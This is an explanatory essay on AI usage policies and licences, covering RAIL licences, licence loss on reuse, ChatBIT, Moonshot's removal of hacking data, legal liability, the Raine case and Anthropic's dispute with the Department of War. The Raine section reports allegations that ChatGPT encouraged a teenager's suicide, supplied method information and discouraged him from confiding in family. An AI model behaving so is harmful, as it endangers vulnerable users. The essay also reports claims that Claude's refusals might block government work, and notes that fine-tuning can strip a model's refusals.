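A *Responsible AI Licence*, or RAIL, lets people use and share a model for anything except a list of forbidden purposes. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argued for such licences on the grounds that ethical guidelines help set norms but are hard to enforce, whereas a model's owner can sue someone who breaks a licence.

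IBM had disclosed that one of its weather models performed very poorly on data from outside the northeastern United States. Contractor and colleagues drafted a clause that forbids using the model to forecast weather outside that region. With a clause like this, a developer could forbid a use that a model card only lists as out of scope.

A usage policy has to be worded specifically enough to apply. Contractor and colleagues cite the licence for JSON, a common data format, which requires that "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." They point out that most users can persuade themselves that they aren't doing evil.

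BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote a RAIL that other developers could adopt. It lists 13 forbidden uses, including harassment, impersonating people without their consent, and fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. It also forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". That would rule out the clinic's app, because the licence has no exception for advice that a clinician has reviewed. The list doesn't mention weapons or military use, so the licence forbids them only where they are illegal.

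The restrictions are meant to bind everyone who later uses the model or a version of it. Suppose a software company fine-tunes a model under this licence to answer customers' emails and publishes the result, and a furniture shop builds a chatbot on it. The company may choose its own licence and charge money, but it must include BigScience's restrictions in that licence as an enforceable term. It must also tell the shop about them and pass on a copy of the original licence. The shop has to do the same in the chatbot's terms of service, because the licence counts online access as distribution. The shop's customers would then be bound by the restrictions too. The restrictions also cover a new model trained to imitate the old one from its outputs.

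Mitchell (2023; not the Mitchell who proposed model cards) points out in *Open RAIL M Unclear* that the clause requires the company to make the restrictions enforceable, but doesn't require it to enforce them and leaves unclear who could. If the shop's chatbot helped someone harass a neighbour, everyone in the chain might have the right to act but no duty to.

BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. BigCode, a related project for models that write code, based its licence on BigScience's but dropped the duty to update. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* acknowledges that its models have no built-in mechanism for restricting them, although a company that hosts one can revoke a user's API key.

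The sample licence from Contractor and colleagues goes further, allowing the owner to disable the model through pre-installed instructions and to take possession of every copy. Both would be hard to do with a downloaded model. Its weights are files of numbers, and whoever runs them also controls the software around them, so they could probably delete the disabling instructions.

Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that licences are useful only if someone enforces them, and that a lone programmer would struggle to enforce one against a large corporation. The owner also has to find out about the breach first. They suggested that licences could require annual audits or periodic reports, which might work for a few business customers but hardly for thousands of anonymous downloaders. In 2025, some of the same researchers, writing with McDuff, concluded that tools for tracking adherence were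 still "severely lacking".

### Do the restrictions survive reuse?

When people modify a model and publish the result, they usually keep its licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face, in which one model was built from the other, and found that the licence had changed in 15% of them. The changes were generally from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. When a model built from Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache or MIT, even though Google requires anyone who passes on a modified Gemma to include Google's terms. Someone who downloads the relabelled model would reasonably conclude that Google had placed no limits on its use.

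The 15% figure covers all licences, including those that never had use restrictions. Most licensed models on Hugging Face have permissive licences from the start, so the share of restricted models that lost their restrictions could be much higher.

Developers are less likely to keep a model's restrictions when they build it into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, for software that uses popular models from Hugging Face. They analysed 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 35.5% of them, the application's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because a permissive licence had replaced one with restrictions on use. When a model had an AI-specific licence with such restrictions, developers kept that type of licence for the application only 0.4% of the time.

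That may exaggerate how often developers break the rules. A typical project of this kind may contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, so the person who runs it would get the model and its terms from the original source. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When the researchers applied the European Union's licence compatibility rules, which don't cover AI-specific terms, they found conflicts in only 3.2% of the links. The 0.4% figure is better evidence that programmers rarely repeat a model's restrictions than that they violate them.

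Carelessness probably explains much of this. Permissive licences impose few conditions, yet people neglect those too. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. Even where a model came with the proper notices, only 5.75% of applications preserved them. Programmers gain almost nothing by dropping a copyright notice, so most of those who drop a list of forbidden uses probably don't intend any of those uses. But the people who use their software can't follow rules they were never given.

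Software could prevent some of these losses. Jewitt, Li and colleagues built a tool that found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. Hugging Face already lets uploaders record which model theirs is based on, so it could warn them when their chosen licence omits the original model's restrictions. Such warnings would be more dependable than expecting every uploader to read the terms.

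None of these studies measured what people did with the models. Relabelling a model doesn't mean someone is using it harmfully, and a person who keeps every notice can still use the model for fraud.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known breach of an open-weight licence came to light because the people responsible published a paper about it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy run by the People's Liberation Army, had trained an early version of Llama further on military data to create ChatBIT, which was designed to process intelligence and support military decisions. Meta's usage policy banned military use and espionage.

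Meta had few options. Its licence let it end the researchers' rights and require them to delete their copies, but it could not check whether they did. It could have sued, though a foreign army was unlikely to comply. It could also have asked websites to remove any public copy of ChatBIT, which would not have affected the copies the researchers held.

In practice, Meta said publicly that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It also argued that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Days later, it announced that it would make Llama available to American agencies and contractors working on defence and national security. (A later section looks at governments as customers.)

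Meta's argument about the outdated model has some merit, because even a ban that worked perfectly might only have changed which model the researchers built on. They could have used a Chinese model such as Qwen, and today they could choose from better ones, several with licences that don't ban military use.

The case is good evidence that a licence can't stop an army that doesn't fear the courts in the licensor's country, but it is weaker evidence about companies that do. American defence contractors apparently needed Meta's permission before they could use Llama openly, which suggests that some of them had taken the ban seriously.

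### Whom a licence can influence

The strongest argument for these licences is their effect on companies with lawyers. Contractor and colleagues point out that corporations review the terms of software before using it, and expect them to obey restrictions even without enforcement, because a lawsuit could be expensive. A hospital's legal department that read BigScience's ban on medical advice would probably reject the model without BigScience needing to know. This would prevent careless harm more than malicious harm, but carelessness is the main danger in a case like the clinic's. The restriction works only if it is still attached to the model when the lawyers review it.

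A licence can also give a hosting platform a reason to act. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face removed a model that imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. Hugging Face cited the licence of the project from which the model had been built, which restricted political uses. The restriction therefore still had an effect after the original project was modified. But the model may well have been satire, so the case also raises concerns about who benefits from such rules. Hugging Face at first redacted its record of the removal request, and revealed part of it only after the press had covered the research.

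Removing a model from a website doesn't delete the copies people already have, though it does make the model harder for newcomers to find.

Moonshot's commercial clause for Kimi K3 might also help limit misuse. The blog Interconnected calls the clause's $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Those platforms therefore have to negotiate with Moonshot, which could require them to monitor for misuse in return for permission. Moonshot would then regain some of the control it gave up by publishing the weights, at least over people who rent the model instead of running it themselves.

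Finally, a licence can state a norm. The licences for BigScience's models, Llama and Gemma all restrict harassment in similar terms. McDuff and colleagues put a free licence generator online, and despite little publicity, people used it to create more than 300 customised licences in 14 months. A French government centre for digital regulation says it prefers open models whose licences don't allow unethical use. So some developers and officials want these rules, but no study seems to have examined whether a restriction changes what downloaders do.

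### Removing the ability before release

A developer that can't control a model after release can still decide what the model learns beforehand. Moonshot did this in 2026 with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It found hacking material in the model's training text and in the practice tasks for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error. It removed the material from both but kept material on general programming, according to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

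Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the unrestricted version scored 90.5% on a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so anyone who switched to it got a better hacking tool than before.

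Moonshot set itself the limited goal of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Whether K3.1 Pro meets that goal depends on how it compares with the best hacking tools already available. It could meet the goal and still help criminals who can't access those tools.

The removal is harder to get around than a licence or a trained refusal. A user can fine-tune a refusal away, and the model still has the knowledge behind it. To restore knowledge that the model never learned, the user would have to collect suitable examples and train a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters on them. A government could afford that, but most criminals probably couldn't. However, the high remaining score suggests that a model can work out a good deal about hacking from ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot chose to keep.

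Honest users also lose something. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, and the removed material would presumably have made K3.1 Pro better at this. A company that hosts its model can relax the filters for a security firm it has vetted, but everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the same weights.

This approach also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave examples of malware out of the training data, but no similar omission would prevent a model from writing a fraudulent letter about a new bank account, because the letter requires only ordinary business English. If a developer thinks the remaining risk is too high, it can keep the weights private and offer the model only through an API, where it can still close a user's account.

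## Do the terms make users legally responsible?

A developer can sue a user who broke its terms, or rely on the terms as a defence when someone sues the developer over harm its model helped to cause. Courts have rarely ruled on either kind of case for AI models, so lawyers argue from older cases about websites, software and physical products.

### Suing a user who breaks the rules

Software companies usually enforce licences through copyright. Copying a program without permission is illegal, so its owner can set conditions on that permission and sue anyone who breaks them. Licences that restrict the use of open-weight models rely on the same method. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that it probably won't work for AI, because developers may not own a copyright in their models or the outputs.

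American copyright protects only work with a human author. The US Copyright Office's view is that nobody owns the output when someone types a prompt and the machine determines how to carry it out. Most developers disclaim ownership of outputs anyway. Their copyright claim to a model's weights is doubtful because, although engineers choose the training data and methods, an automated process sets the billions of numbers. The weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't cover methods of operation. A developer probably does own the code that runs the model, but users can replace it with other software.

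If users don't need permission to copy a model, the developer can't punish them by withdrawing that permission. It would have to sue for breach of contract instead, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicks "I agree" when opening an account is bound even if they didn't read the terms, but someone who downloads a re-uploaded model with no terms attached probably isn't.

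A developer may be unable to enforce even a valid contract because of *pre-emption*, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and copyright law is federal. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, didn't own the lyrics, but it accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because Genius was trying to use a contract to control copying, which copyright law governs. Courts in some other parts of the country follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision under which pre-emption almost never defeats a contract claim. A developer's chances of enforcing its terms may therefore depend on where it sues.

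Whether the terms can be enforced also depends on the rule. Henderson and Lemley think bans on training rival models are the most likely to fail, since they closely resemble Genius's claim and also restrict competition. Rules against harmful uses have a better chance. If a group used ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign, OpenAI could argue that it objected to the deception rather than the copying. But in 2024 a California judge ruled against the social network X, which had tried to use its terms to stop a company from collecting public posts. If other courts adopt the judge's reasoning, even rules against harmful uses could be at risk.

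A developer that shows a user broke its terms must still prove what the breach cost it. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write 400 letters, the victims lose money, while the developer may have earned a subscription fee. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to establish, at least when the complaint is about how someone used a model's outputs. They also point out that developers have a reason not to sue. Many train their models on websites whose terms forbid it, and if courts enforce AI companies' terms, that could help those websites sue the developers.

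When they wrote, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. They would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. A prosecutor could then act even if the developer had no interest in suing. In 2024, for example, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make fake nude images. But laws can't replace every rule, because the US Constitution prevents governments from banning some hate speech that a company may forbid on its own service.

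Even if this argument is right, providers keep most of their practical power. OpenAI can close an account without holding a copyright or going to court, and cautious companies may still follow a licence that a court might not enforce.

### Suits by Microsoft and Meta

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. It accused the group of using stolen customer credentials to reach its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models, and generating thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it also wanted to deter others.

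Microsoft's legal grounds fit Henderson and Lemley's account. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on federal laws against hacking, bypassing technical protections, misusing trademarks and racketeering. It adds two claims under Virginia law, for interfering with Microsoft's property and with contracts, but doesn't claim that the defendants breached a contract with Microsoft. The company also sued three alleged users who, it said, had gained access unlawfully but didn't appear to have made anything its terms forbid.

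A customer who made the same images through a paid account would be harder to sue, because the stolen credentials gave Microsoft a claim that a breach of its usage policy alone might not have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may lawfully use a computer system do not break the federal hacking law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that using prompts to get around a model's refusal counts as hacking.

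Meta sued Joy Timeline, the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, a group of apps that produced fake nude images of real women. According to Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025), Meta accused the company of placing more than 87,000 ads that broke Meta's rules. It sought an order to stop the ads, along with $289,200 for the cost of investigating and removing them. Bellingcat describes the rules but not the legal claim Meta based on them.

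Like Meta, a developer could address the problem of proving damages by adding up what it spent on finding and stopping a misuser. Meta's figure comes to about $3.30 an ad. The developer may still struggle to collect the money. Joy Timeline had issued shares worth HK$100, or about $13, and Bellingcat linked two more companies to the apps. Someone who runs such a business can leave a judgment against one company unpaid and continue through another.

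Microsoft has also sued for breach of contract in a case that wasn't about AI. internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes the case, which was against people accused of selling certificates that made malicious software look trustworthy. Two of them had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts with Microsoft. People normally have to accept a provider's terms to open an account, but a thief using someone else's key may never have seen them.

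### What the terms require of users

Companies' terms are much more thorough about protecting the company from its users. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) analysed the terms of 86 tools, collected between January and May 2025.

| What the terms do | Number of tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude or limit warranties, the promises that a product will work properly | 84 | 97.7% |
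| Rule out some types of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| Require the user to indemnify the provider | 75 | 87.2% |
| Purport to void negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Fix or cap the damages a user can recover | 72 | 83.7% |
| Send disputes to arbitration, often with exceptions | 47 | 54.7% |
| Promise to indemnify the user if an output infringes copyright | 2 | 2.3% |

Someone who asks an image generator for a friendly cartoon dog may get one that looks like a film studio's character. If the studio sues the provider, the provider could demand that the user cover its losses. In 80% of the indemnity clauses, simply using the service can trigger the duty to pay. Many tools' terms also require users to promise that their use won't infringe anyone's copyright, although users can't predict what the model will produce. Newman and Sawicki call these users "copyright crumple zones", after the parts of a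 car that absorb the force of a crash.

The caps on damages can be very low. Adobe Firefly's terms limit damages to $100 or three months' payments, whichever is greater. Someone who paid $20 a month and lost $30,000 through the company's fault could recover only $100 if a court enforced the cap. However, Adobe is one of the two providers that promise to indemnify users in some circumstances.

Companies include some of these terms without knowing whether they are enforceable. American courts increasingly uphold clauses that void negligence claims, but not in every case. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had made a patient sign away his right to sue for negligence before admitting him. California's supreme court refused to enforce the clause because patients need care and can't bargain over the terms. The clinic would face that precedent if it used a similar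 clause to avoid responsibility for its app.

Even unenforceable clauses can discourage people from suing, and Newman and Sawicki think this is one reason companies use them. They propose that lawmakers void some one-sided terms and consider penalizing companies that use many of them.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

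In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed it partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, banned its use for self-harm, and told users not to get around its safeguards. It also relied on a clause in which users accept that they use ChatGPT at their own risk. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

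The family's lawyer replied that ChatGPT had behaved as OpenAI designed it to. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. In an amended complaint, the family alleges that OpenAI had weakened its rules before his death by replacing an instruction to refuse such conversations with one to stay in them.

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether the terms protect OpenAI. Both sides' central facts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still say dangerous things in between. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect after Adam's death, addresses this by requiring operators both to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing suicidal content.

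### Foreseeable misuse and safer designs

A person can misuse a product and still win a lawsuit against its maker. For misuse to be a complete defence to a product-liability claim in California, the company must show that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI's terms may weaken this defence. By banning the use of ChatGPT for self-harm and building a system to detect it, the company showed that it expected some users to try.

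Warnings don't necessarily protect a manufacturer either. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law that many courts follow. Its 1965 summary of product liability let a seller assume that customers would read and obey a warning. Under the 1998 version, which rejected that assumption, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a danger must do so instead of using a warning that leaves a significant risk.

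The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, although a label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The tyre exploded and badly injured him. The court upheld the finding that the tyre was defective, because a stronger design was available that would have made such explosions less likely.

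If a court treats ChatGPT like the tyre, the main question will be whether OpenAI could reasonably have made it safer, for example by ending conversations or alerting a parent after repeated flags. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, which suggests that such controls were feasible, but not that they would have saved Adam.

A court might not treat ChatGPT like the tyre. Product liability developed around physical goods, and judges have been reluctant to apply it to ideas, such as bad advice in a book. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI over another teenager's suicide, but only insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule. Design and ideas are hard to separate in a chatbot, because its designers' choices affect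 the user mainly through what it says.

### People who never agreed to the terms

The 1998 summary also states that a seller of new products can't use disclaimers or waivers to defeat a valid claim for physical injury. OpenAI's "own risk" clause would therefore give the company little protection against a product claim in a court that followed the summary. The clause might protect it more against a negligence claim, depending on the state and how careless the company had been.

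The clause is weaker still when the user is a minor. California law generally lets people cancel contracts they made as minors, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel them. Adam's parents are also suing for their own loss, and letting their son use a computer did not bind them to OpenAI's terms.

A developer's terms protect it least against claims by people who never accepted them. Relatives of people shot at Florida State University in April 2025 have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman prepare. The victims of an attack like that, or the one in Tumbler Ridge, may never have used ChatGPT, and an attacker who accepts a usage policy can't waive the rights of the people he shoots. The policy could still be evidence of what OpenAI foresaw or of the care it took.

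A user's promises don't bind state governments either. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states' attorneys general followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Warnings may matter more in these cases, because OpenAI can cite them as evidence that it didn't mislead people. The states can answer that small print doesn't correct the impression that the rest of the product gives.

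### Autonomy and causation

OpenAI's defence does not depend only on its terms. Adults, including novelists, nurses and grieving relatives, may have legitimate reasons to discuss suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A chatbot that ended all these conversations would turn away some people who had nobody else to talk to. A court that compares ChatGPT with a safer design should count the people that design would hurt as well as those it would protect.

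That argument is stronger for adults than for a 16-year-old, and for letting a conversation continue than for giving information about methods. It also doesn't depend on the usage policy. If adults should be free to use a product in a risky way, that is a reason to allow the use rather than forbid it in the terms and blame users afterwards.

The family must also show that ChatGPT contributed substantially to Adam's death, though it need not have been the only cause. OpenAI says he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and had told other people, who did not respond. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link to what others did earlier, but they make exceptions. The Florida State families face a similar difficulty, since the gunman chose to shoot. OpenAI has said ChatGPT gave him factual answers available from public sources.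 If he would have learned the same things from a search engine, the families will struggle to show that the chatbot made a difference.

These questions depend on what the chatbot said and what would have happened otherwise. A court can find for OpenAI on causation without deciding that Adam's breach of the terms made him responsible.

### When a reviewer misses the mistake

Responsibility is easier to assign when a professional has approved the model's answer. If the clinic's app recommends ten times the right dose and a clinician approves it, the patient can sue the clinician for malpractice and the clinic as her employer. The clinician can't use the app's recommendation as an excuse, because her job was to check it.

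The developer could argue that it had warned the clinic and relied on her to catch mistakes. American drug makers have a similar defence, the *learned intermediary* rule, under which a company that properly warns the doctor usually need not warn the patient. But this defence applies to claims about missing warnings, not bad design. The patient could also argue that reviewers' mistakes are foreseeable, since radiologists and other doctors often accept wrong advice from a model.

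Suppose a jury put the patient's loss at $500,000 and held the clinic 60% responsible and the developer 40%. The developer would owe the patient $200,000. Under an indemnity clause like the one in OpenAI's contract, it could then ask the clinic to reimburse that amount, leaving the clinic to bear the whole loss. The clause wouldn't change the patient's rights, only which company pays in the end, and it would protect the developer only if the clinic had the money or insurance to pay.

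### Shifting duties under the EU's AI Act

In the EU, a developer's written restrictions can change who has to meet regulatory duties. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a business that takes a system not classed as high-risk and changes its intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If an employer turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, for instance, the employer must manage the risks, prepare the technical documentation and have the system assessed. (These duties start only when the Act's high-risk rules do, which the Commission proposed to delay.)

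The original provider must normally help by sharing information and giving technical access, but it does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms can therefore leave the employer with more duties and less help in meeting them. The developer of the underlying model would still have to provide the documentation that Article 53 requires.

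A term that excludes a use has to match how the company sells the product, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company that advertised its chatbot for screening applicants would struggle to argue that its terms excluded hiring. Anthropic's usage policy permits use in hiring with human review and disclosure, so it is harder to argue that an employer who follows the policy has changed the system's intended purpose.

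### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, not the AI Act's division of duties, sets out who compensates a person injured by a product that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it can make the manufacturer pay without proof of negligence. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

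Article 15 forbids companies to limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person by contract. The previous 1985 directive had a similar rule, but it was unclear whether it covered software. If a defect in the model caused the clinic's app to injure a patient in France, both the clinic and the model's developer might be liable, and neither could rely on a clause the patient had accepted. The two businesses could still agree on how to divide the compensation.

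The directive takes much the same approach to warnings and misuse as the 1998 American summary. A court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some misuse. The directive's preamble states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A court can still reduce a company's liability if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive also makes defects easier to prove. For example, a court can presume a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

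The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the homeowner whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim would need another legal basis. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves such cases largely to national law.

It is also uncertain whether the directive covers a chatbot's bad advice. Under its preamble, software counts as a product but information does not. In 2021, the EU's top court ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that a wrong dose is the same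 kind of mistake. The patient could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's error, while the software produced the error itself.

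## Can a developer hold a government to its usage policy?

A clinic that dislikes a usage policy can accept it or choose another model. A government can also demand different terms and use its legal powers against a developer that refuses. In 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) did both to Anthropic.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the background in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

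The department's terms were already looser than Anthropic's public usage policy. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a person making the decision. At first the department did not treat these limits as a danger. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

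That autumn, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

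Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," but they didn't reach a deal.

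### Who should decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The argument is that voters choose the president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the department, but nobody elects a software supplier. The department also needs to know in advance what its tools will do. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company for permission when it needed an exception to one of the limits, but an officer with missiles approaching might not have time to call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

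The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If that is right, the two limits would have barely restricted what the department wanted to do, but it is also unclear what they would have added to the law.

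Anthropic answered that existing law was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records from a data broker, and could then use a model to turn millions of them into detailed accounts of people's lives. Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly on technical grounds, because it didn't think Claude could carry it out reliably and a mistake could kill people. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

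Anthropic's case seems strongest on weapons, because a developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails. Anthropic has no such expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow. But a company can decline a sale without that expertise, and the department doesn't have to buy a product that comes with conditions. In March, Lin noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the department could find another supplier (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). The lawsuits also concern the penalties the department imposed.

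### Why two courts disagreed

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
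| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Against the department, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by 2–1 |

Lin held that a company doesn't become a saboteur by openly insisting on a contract term. The department had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but it had no evidence that the company could do so. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

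The D.C. Circuit used the broader definition. Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, which the majority held amounts to "manipulating" the product, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

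The examples of Claude failing the government seem weak. In the example Lin discusses, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The courts also drew different conclusions from an incident during an overseas military operation. The majority described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use there, which left the department unsure how the model would behave. Lin found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a comment to a software vendor. No evidence showed that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

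Katsas and Lin disagreed about motive too. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years and the department had acted only when the talks failed. A month earlier, Lin had noted that nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The timing can't settle this, because Amodei rejected the contract term and criticised the government's position in the same statement. The officials' words support both readings. Hegseth complained about the refusal of access, but also about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo cited the company's hostility in the press.

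Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and warned that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

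For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The California court's injunction still blocks the other designation and related action by other agencies, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

### What Anthropic can see on classified networks

Even if Anthropic had won every argument, it would have struggled to enforce its two limits, which Lin's order describes as purely contractual. Claude Gov's monitoring gives each of the department's prompts a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. The company also can't change a model or shut it down after delivering it.

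Anthropic therefore knows less about how the department uses Claude than about how a business with zero data retention does, because its classifiers still check the business's requests. It is more like a developer whose model people have downloaded, except that Anthropic knows who has the model and can refuse to supply the next version. If an analyst used Claude to build profiles of 10,000 Americans, Anthropic would probably find out only from a contractor, a whistleblower or a journalist. Anyone who told the company might be disclosing classified information.

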